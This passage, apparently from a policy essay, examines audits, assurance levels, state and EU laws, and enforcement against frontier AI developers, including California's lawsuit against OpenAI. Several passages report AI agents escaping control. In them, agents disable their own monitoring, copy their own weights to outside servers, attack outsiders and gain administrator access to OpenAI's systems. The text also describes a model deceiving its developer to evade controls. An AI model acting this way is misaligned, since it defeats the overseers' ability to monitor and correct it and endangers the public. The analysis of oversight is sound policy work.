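| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package is hard to justify except as practice for more thorough audits. An accountant with little knowledge of AI would check a vague policy against an organisation chart, and the company could then announce that it had undergone an independent review.

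### What a company gains and risks

The most likely benefit of a compliance audit is that staff follow the policy more carefully because they expect somebody to check. Homewood and colleagues cite studies from other fields in which employees worked better when they expected an audit. They also note that employees sometimes tell an auditor about problems they haven't raised with senior management. Audits also help directors, who otherwise depend on management's account of compliance.

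A developer's rivals may gain the most from a compliance audit. A company whose safeguards depend on what its competitors do has to guess at their practices. A credible audit would replace some of that guesswork with evidence, which would make joint promises easier to keep.

An audit also exposes secrets, since auditors may learn how a company protects its model weights and where the protection is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but the count covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence about auditors in particular. Banks and cloud companies routinely let outsiders review their security. A company can limit the danger by keeping documents in a supervised room and logging what each auditor reads.

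False assurance seems to me the more serious problem. Suppose Calder made 200 decisions under its policy last year and got 5 of them wrong. An auditor who examines 20 at random has a 59 per cent chance of missing all 5 mistakes. She can then truthfully report that she found no breach, and a newspaper can shorten her finding to a claim that Calder follows its safety policy.

Employees may also hold back because they fear their managers, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. At OpenAI, the October dismissals may give them another reason. Lawyers may encourage silence, because a report showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and a clear statement of what staff may tell the auditor. The statement, which costs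 almost nothing, would probably help most.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader audit. The auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI, which most safety policies leave out.

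They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might test Calder's public chatbot thoroughly while Calder's engineers use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Calder might connect the chatbot to a new tool the week after the audit. Or its customer-facing service might be secure while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

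The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already, in January 2026 |
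| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, safety cases, decision records, interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Model weights, training data, safety-related internal messages, and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027, if significant investment began soon |
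| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, short-notice visits by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, on the same condition |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Below AAL-3, the auditor has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving her. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and they suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI.

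The cost estimates are very uncertain by the paper's own account, and the last one looks low for several teams inspecting hardware around the clock. But the lower levels are clearly affordable. A company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years could pay for a $1 million audit every year with about 0.3 per cent of that budget.

Only AAL-1 was feasible when the proposal appeared. METR's access at Anthropic now goes beyond AAL-2 in some respects, which suggests that companies can grant this much without disaster. But METR is mainly assessing risk, and a full AAL-2 audit would also have to check whether the company followed its own release procedure. Several people who wrote the proposal work at organisations that would carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in demand for the audits.

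### One clause, checked three ways

Access matters even for one clearly worded promise. Suppose Calder has adopted the rewritten clause on biological risk. The clause requires a trial with at least 100 novices for every new or retrained model, and extra safeguards if the confidence interval for the model's advantage reaches 15 marks.

An auditor starts with the public documents for a new model, Calder 5. According to the system card, 100 novices took part, and those with the model scored 6 marks higher than those without it, with an interval from −2 to 14. The interval ends below 15, and Calder released the model without the extra safeguards. From these documents, the auditor can tell that Calder's published account is consistent with its policy, but not whether the account is true.

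Next she reads the company's records, which show that 108 novices took part and that staff excluded 8 of them for not completing a final questionnaire. With all 108 included, the advantage is 8 marks and the interval reaches about 15.5, so Calder should have applied the safeguards. The clause has no rule on excluding participants. The staff may have had a sound reason, but they made the decision the day after they saw the marks. She can conclude that Calder's compliance depends on an exclusion nobody had planned, and that the public couldn't have known this.

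Finally, Calder gives her direct access to the released model and the stored copy from the trial. She sends both the same few thousand questions and finds that their answers differ far more than chance would explain. When she asks, engineers tell her they retrained the model after the trial to make it more polite. The policy requires a new trial after any retraining, so this is a clear breach. The records didn't show the retraining because nobody had thought it worth recording.

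With direct access alone, she would have missed the 8 novices, so she needed the records as well. Neither would have revealed a secret model on a server she didn't know existed. Whether there was a breach is also a separate question from whether there was a danger. Making the model more polite may have had no effect on its abilities in biology, while the disputed exclusion may have left customers with a model that needed stronger safeguards.

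### What the laws require

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as the main difference from the laws in California and New York. The Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own policy, according to FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

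Illinois SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer hires the auditor, who must be competent and have no financial interest in the company. The auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted report and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

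California's SB 813 sets rules for organisations that audit AI systems, but explicitly states that no developer has to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 9 September (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for these "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems, and procedures for suspending organisations. The companies they assess can pay them at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency.

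A developer might still want an audit under SB 813 because it could help in a lawsuit. Under one clause, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a developer gets some credit for inviting scrutiny but can't use an auditor's certificate to end the case. However, the clause refers to the audit having taken place, so a court would need to ask what the auditor found.

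The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals mainly with testing. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full assessment. It is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

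Both exemptions have a sensible purpose, because retesting every minor variant would waste scarce evaluators' time. But the developer is the first to judge whether its model is similar enough, or whether no suitable evaluator was available. According to Homewood and colleagues, the Code's third draft recommended that companies assess their own compliance with their policies.

The most ambitious proposal is the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July. It separates compliance audits from reviews of adequacy, which the other laws mostly combine. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verification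 organisation to judge at least every six months whether its policy and practices are adequate.

| Law or code | Who must have a review | Standard | Who picks the reviewer | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer's own policy | Developer | State officials receive the report; violations of the law carry fines |
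| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | State law and recognised audit standards | Whoever commissions the audit | No automatic penalty; a court may consider the audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk, subject to two exemptions | The risks of the model | Developer | Developer weighs the result in deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance | Large developers | The developer's own policy, which must meet federal minimums | Developer | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day; court orders |
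| FRONTIER Act, adequacy | Very large developers | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Developer, among licensed organisations | Developer must respond; the government can suspend a model if the danger is imminent |

The federal fines can add up to more than they first appear to, but still to much less than delay would cost. Calder could owe $90 million for breaching one rule for 90 days, while a delay of the same length would cost it $1 billion. A court order to comply would deter Calder much more than the fines.

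The adequacy rules do not always require a developer to fix a serious weakness that a verifier finds. The developer has 14 days to say what it has done or plans to do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier has another 7 to say whether that is enough. The section lists fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but none for continuing unchanged after the verifier's negative opinion. The bill leaves the Department of Commerce to write rules on when corrections become compulsory. Until it did, a developer could meet every response deadline without correcting anything, unless the danger was imminent.

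The bill hasn't passed and may change a great deal. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Democrats then won both houses of Congress. By 1 December his co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

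### When the developer writes the standard

The main objection to compliance audits is that they reward weak rules. Suppose an AI developer, Calder, has a safety policy with 40 promises that an auditor can check, and it keeps 38. A rival makes only 5 and keeps them all. The auditor reports two breaches at Calder and none at the rival, though Calder does far more for safety. If breaches also bring fines, Calder's lawyers will recommend deleting the promises that are hardest to keep.

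This may already be happening. xAI removed its numerical limit on dishonesty from the loss-of-control section of its policy after California began requiring developers to follow their published policies. The timing is consistent with the objection, but xAI may have had other reasons, and no law requires it to use the benchmark behind that limit.

An auditor can reduce the problem by reporting how many of a company's commitments could be checked. Homewood and colleagues suggest that auditors point out commitments that are too vague to assess. If the rival's report listed 5 promises as kept and 31 as too vague to audit, its clean record would look much less impressive. Readers could also see from one year to the next whether a company was removing checkable promises.

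Legislators can also prescribe what a policy must cover. One version of the Illinois bill lists subjects such as the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. A developer could not omit a listed subject, but it could still set an undemanding threshold for it. Calder, for example, could comply by promising safeguards only for a model that can design a new pandemic virus without human help.

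The objection therefore holds against the Illinois law as a way to make policies stricter, but it is a weaker argument against having audits at all. Without audits, a company can publish strict rules and ignore them, and the public would find out only by accident. Compliance audits give people more reason to trust that a company follows its existing policy, but someone else still has to decide whether the policy is good enough.

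An independent standard-setter could do that. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the American board that oversees auditors, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced safety standards" for companies that go further, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law drops the commission and requires an existing agency to consider standards that others have published and to consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

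The engineers have knowledge the agency needs, but they will also be advising on how to judge the people who audit their employers. The FRONTIER Act assigns the task more clearly to the government. A Department of Commerce official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for all large developers' safety policies and would then review them every year. Its success would depend on how demanding those minimums were, and the department would face the same uncertainty about the technology that leads companies to write vague rules.

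### Private verifiers with a public licence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" as a way round that uncertainty. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve it. Each company must buy regulation from one of them. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of one that fails. Officials need to know only whether the regulators are producing the right results, not the best way to test a model.

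The FRONTIER Act applies much of this idea to its verifiers. An applicant submits its own methods and a plan for keeping them up to date, and Commerce grants a licence if it finds them adequate. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, argues that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" will work, unlike perfect rules fixed in law.

The approach depends on a clear public outcome, but the one in the bill is weak. A developer must reduce risk only enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Calder 5 is expected to bring society $200 billion in benefits, with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer left out a $1 billion safeguard that could halve the risk, because the definition doesn't depend on whether a cheap improvement is available.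 The verifier also has to estimate the benefits, and the developer will have plenty of optimistic material about them.

Because the developer chooses its verifier, verifiers could also compete by being lenient instead of being good, as the Gujarat auditors and the credit rating agencies did. The bill bars financial conflicts of interest and requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. But a verifier with no shares in Calder still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants Calder's contract.

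A verifier that could lose its licence for being lenient has some financial reason to be strict. Suppose Calder, a developer, pays its verifier $3 million a year and would leave if the verifier were strict, while losing the licence would cost the verifier $30 million in future income. Being lenient is more profitable unless it carries more than a 10 per cent chance each year of losing the licence. Disasters that expose leniency are too rare to create that much risk on their own. If the government repeated one in four assessments, and each repeat had a 50 per cent chance of exposing leniency, the risk would be 12.5 per cent and being strict would be more profitable.

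Under the bill, Commerce could order an extra assessment of this kind at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. It could also withdraw a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had passed turned out not to be safe enough, whether or not a disaster had happened. A verifier that had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction would keep its licence. This protects honest verifiers whose clients ignore them, though it may also tempt verifiers to recommend every correction they can think of.

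But Commerce doesn't have to order any repeat assessments, and the bill removes most of the other pressure on verifiers. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they couldn't sue at all if the verifier had followed the rules. Some protection is necessary, because a small nonprofit couldn't insure itself against a trillion-dollar claim and would refuse the work. But a careless verifier would risk only its reputation and its licence. That makes regular repeat assessments much more important, and a fixed minimum number each year would stop a busy or friendly department from skipping them.

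## Reporting to regulators, whistleblowers and enforcement

A verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would still want the developer's next contract, whereas a public authority doesn't depend on the developer for work, and the developer can't replace it with a friendlier one. Unlike any evaluator, the authority can also set deadlines, demand evidence under threat of a penalty and ask a court to stop a dangerous practice. But under most of the laws now in force, it starts from a safety policy that the developer wrote.

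### Duties and deadlines

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

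When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's model closely but allows much less time to report an incident. It also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services.

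The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signatories must give their safety policies to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

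| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety policy | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Give the AI Office the unredacted text |
| Changes to the policy | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Send to the AI Office within five business days |
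| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protections for safety staff | General state labour law | General EU whistleblower law, plus a promise by signatories not to retaliate |

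Suppose Calder's staff discover on 20 March that an agent switched off its monitoring on 1 March and copied its own weights to an outside server. If the event is reportable in all three jurisdictions, Calder must notify New York by 23 March, the AI Office by 25 March and California by 4 April. All three deadlines are counted from the day the company discovers the event, so a developer with poor monitoring can report later.

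California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to the weights, death or injury after loss of control, or damage from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

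No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, so it would have to fit the fourth category to be reportable. The attack began in a test of hacking skills, and lawyers could argue about whether that test was designed to provoke the agents' actions against OpenAI's own controls. California may therefore not have required OpenAI to report it.

### What the developer still decides

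SB 53 requires a developer's safety policy to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights, the risks of internal use and outside evaluation. The law doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold or what must happen when it does. A developer could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluation by writing that it hires evaluators when it finds them useful.

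Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) uses its own list of principles to assess SB 53, and rates the law "vague" on safety, accountability and governance. The analysis points out that SB 53 does not ban the deployment of dangerous models, require independent audits or establish a dedicated regulator.

The law settles some matters that developers used to decide for themselves. A single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is much higher. Developers must also keep, for five years, any material they redact, so that investigators can ask for it later.

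A developer has more freedom over its confidential filings. It can propose "another reasonable schedule" instead of reporting every three months, and it sends a summary rather than the test records. An official who reads that the risk from internal use is low therefore has little evidence to check that claim against.

The European rules regulate the content of a safety policy more than California's do. The Code asks signatories to define tiers of risk and say which ones they would accept. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, shows what such a policy might look like, with placeholder sections for the developer to complete. A signatory still chooses its own tiers, but the AI Act separately requires it to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer can meet its duty under California law to follow its own policy even if that policy is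 weak, but the Commission can decide that the same policy isn't enough.

Politics explains some of the difference. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows American state bills to June 2026, finds that modest laws matching industry practice passed while the most demanding bills failed. Late amendments also made SB 53 milder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

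### Anthropic's second policy

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. In December it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained in force as a voluntary policy.

Gallagher calls the new compliance document "significantly thinner". She says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, so Anthropic is legally bound only by vague promises, while its detailed ones are voluntary. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the document, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to satisfy.

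Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects what it believes best practice should be as AI develops, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. This purpose is reasonable because if every experimental promise carried a possible fine, the company's lawyers would want fewer of them, and outsiders would lose a useful statement of what Anthropic thinks developers should do.

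The binding document also covers a broader set of threats, including cyberattack, radiological and nuclear weapons and, according to Anthropic (2026), harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear weapons and cyberattack, so Anthropic needed a text that dealt with them. But a longer list of threats doesn't answer Gallagher's complaint, which is about what Anthropic must do once a model reaches a tier.

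The split mattered two months later, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. In December the company had written that SB 53 would ensure developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Anthropic dropped the promise openly and explained why, but if only the compliance document counts under SB 53, the law never gave the public a claim on that promise.

California could dispute that reading. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, which also describes Anthropic's voluntary policy. The law doesn't specify whether a developer with two such documents can choose which one binds it. This question also affects OpenAI, which has had two since May.

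The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance document. If Anthropic claimed to be running a filter that it had switched off, the state could seek a penalty. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it doesn't stop a company from changing its plans.

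Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing a table of every promise in its voluntary policy, showing which ones also appear in the binding document. Readers could then see how much of the policy California can enforce, and whether that share shrinks over time.

### Whom an employee may tell

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. Of these, tips are the most likely to reveal a breach inside the company, such as Calder's retraining of a model after its safety trial.

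SB 53 gives its strongest protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with power to investigate.

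The law also helps whistleblowers in court. An employee has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The higher standard helps because an employer can usually find some rule that an employee has broken. The court can also order temporary relief while the case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

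Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates and tell directors and officers about the reports every quarter, leaving out any director or officer accused in a report.

Late amendments removed contractors from the law's protection, according to the committee's analysis. A product engineer can rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reports a violation. But if she reports a serious danger that breaks no law, she may have no protection, even though a colleague on the safety team would be protected for making the same report.

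SB 53 also leaves outside evaluators off the list of people an employee may tell. This omission matters because one researcher in the OpenAI dismissals says the company objected to how he communicated with METR. SB 53 might not have protected those conversations, however important they were to the investigation. Legislators could add evaluators whom the developer has invited in. These evaluators would already have signed confidentiality agreements, so the risk to trade secrets would be small.

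### What a fine adds to the calculation

In the original decision model, a developer declares a threshold crossed when the probability *p* that a model has crossed it, multiplied by the developer's loss *L* if it has and the developer keeps quiet, exceeds the cost *C* of declaring. Now suppose the law imposes a fine *F* on a developer that failed to declare a dangerous model, and that the authorities detect and prove the failure with probability *q*. Declaring pays when

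*p* × (*L* + *qF*) > *C*

For Calder, *C* is $1 billion and *L* is $5 billion, so without a fine it declares once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. The last two rows below show the fine needed to reach a chosen cut-off.

| Fine | Chance of detection and proof | Calder declares above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| $1 million, the Californian maximum | 50% | 19.998% |
| $1.2 billion, or 3 per cent of a $40 billion turnover | 5% | 19.8% |
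| $1.2 billion | 50% | 17.9% |
| $1.2 billion | 100% | 16.1% |
| $10 billion | 50% | 10% |
| $190 billion | 50% | 1%, society's cut-off |

The Californian fine has almost no effect on the cut-off, and even the maximum European fine, which regulators don't always impose, moves it by only about two percentage points. California's limit applies to each violation, so fines for repeated breaches could add up, but Calder would have to commit 1,200 violations to owe as much as one maximum European fine.

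Even a small fine can get a company to comply when compliance is cheap. If an incident report takes $100,000 of staff time, a 50 per cent chance of a $1 million fine is reason enough to file it. SB 53's penalties are therefore better suited to making companies publish documents and send reports than to making them delay a model. The exception is a report that would cause a scandal or a lawsuit, because filing it would cost the company much more than staff time.

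The wording of the duty can matter as much as the size of the fine. The formula assumes that Calder owes nothing if its model turns out to be harmless. Suppose its policy instead requires safeguards unless testing rules out the danger. Calder would then be in breach whenever it released a model without safeguards on inconclusive evidence, even if the model was safe. It would risk the fine in every such case, so adding safeguards would pay when

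*p* × *L* + *qF* > *C*

If the developer has the burden of proof, a $1.2 billion fine with a 50 per cent chance of detection lowers the cut-off to 8 per cent ((1 − 0.6) ÷ 5), much further than the 17.9 per cent under the first formula. Under the Californian approach, however, the developer writes the policy and can decide who has the burden.

### Orders, lawsuits and publicity

Courts and regulators can also order a company to stop. If Calder kept quiet and an authority then made it wait three months anyway, the order would cost it about $1 billion. A 50 per cent chance of such an order would lower the cut-off to about 18 per cent, much the same as with the large European fine. An order to hand over the $1 billion gained by launching early would have a similar effect.

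Another advantage of an order to stop is that it can prevent harm even if the threat of it didn't influence the company. The AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty, so an attorney general who wants a court to change how a developer works has to use another law.

Liability to victims raises *L* directly. SB 53 does not change victims' claims, because its duties add to those under other laws and only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that even if Congress passed a strict federal law, it preserve state claims outside any narrow area it chose to regulate. The proposal goes against the company's financial interest, because developers would generally pay less if complying with a federal law protected them from lawsuits.

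Lawsuits can also affect the individuals who make the decision. The model treats Calder as one decision-maker, but its chief executive might gain from a launch and leave before any damages are due. The Florida Attorney General's Office is trying to hold OpenAI's Sam Altman personally liable in a case about harm to ChatGPT users. If courts accepted such claims, executives would have more to lose from a lenient decision, though they might also hesitate to write down their doubts.

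Publicity may be the most expensive penalty for a company that depends on trust. If the $1.2 billion fine came with $5 billion in lost business, Calder's cut-off would fall to about 12 per cent. California gives up much of this effect by keeping incident reports confidential and publishing only anonymised totals once a year. Developers may report more frankly as a result, but customers can't tell from the totals which companies have repeatedly lost control of their models.

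### California's case against OpenAI

In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company and the nonprofit foundation that oversees it. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

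Public authorities can have conflicts of interest too. California sued OpenAI even though the state had a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the AI industry brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

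The suit has two legal grounds. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. The other is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

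The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out safeguards while training and testing its models, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also describes other incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

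International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's figure needs careful reading because it comes from the company's own reports, and not all of the incidents were attacks on outsiders. A developer that checks thoroughly for failures will also report more of them than one that doesn't.

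The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, a state with subpoena power got less information than the outside investigators whom OpenAI invited in August. OpenAI may have been more forthcoming with those investigators because it had agreed the questions with them.

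OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. His first argument could help OpenAI rebut the claim that its testing was unreasonable. It is a weaker answer to the deception claim, because other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing accurate.

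The dispute over the subpoenas should be easier to settle because a judge can compare what the state asked for with what OpenAI sent. No court has ruled on any of the allegations yet.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. One defendant would need to commit 400,000 violations to owe $1 billion, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court orders it seeks may matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), they would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, which SB 53 doesn't specifically require.

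### Does any case rest on a broken safety policy?

The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to accusing it of breaking its safety policy. But the complaint's title page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, and the $2,500 penalty is far below SB 53's maximum. The alleged breach of policy mainly supports the argument that OpenAI misled people. Because the unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, the state could use a violation of SB 53 as part of its case.

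The older laws are practical to rely on because they let a court order changes and don't depend on how a developer worded its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as breaking one's own policy under SB 53 "remains legally unclear". In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, California would have had to show that OpenAI misread its own table, whereas to prove deception it only has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what OpenAI did.

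Other American actions are less relevant here because none is known to rest mainly on a developer's breach of its published safety policy. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including children. A group of attorneys general has also demanded answers about the July attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation isn't an accusation, but the commission could treat a safety policy as a promise to consumers.

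The European Commission has the clearest powers to bring such a case. Its first formal step would usually be a request for information. Under the AI Act, it can fine a developer up to the same 3 per cent of turnover for an incomplete or misleading answer. California, by contrast, is complaining about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas in a lawsuit that could take years. The Commission can also examine a model directly, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what the developer sends.

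American enforcement could weaken before anyone tests SB 53 in court. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety policies or independent verification. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress followed the recommendation, developers could again be accountable mainly to themselves for following their safety policies.
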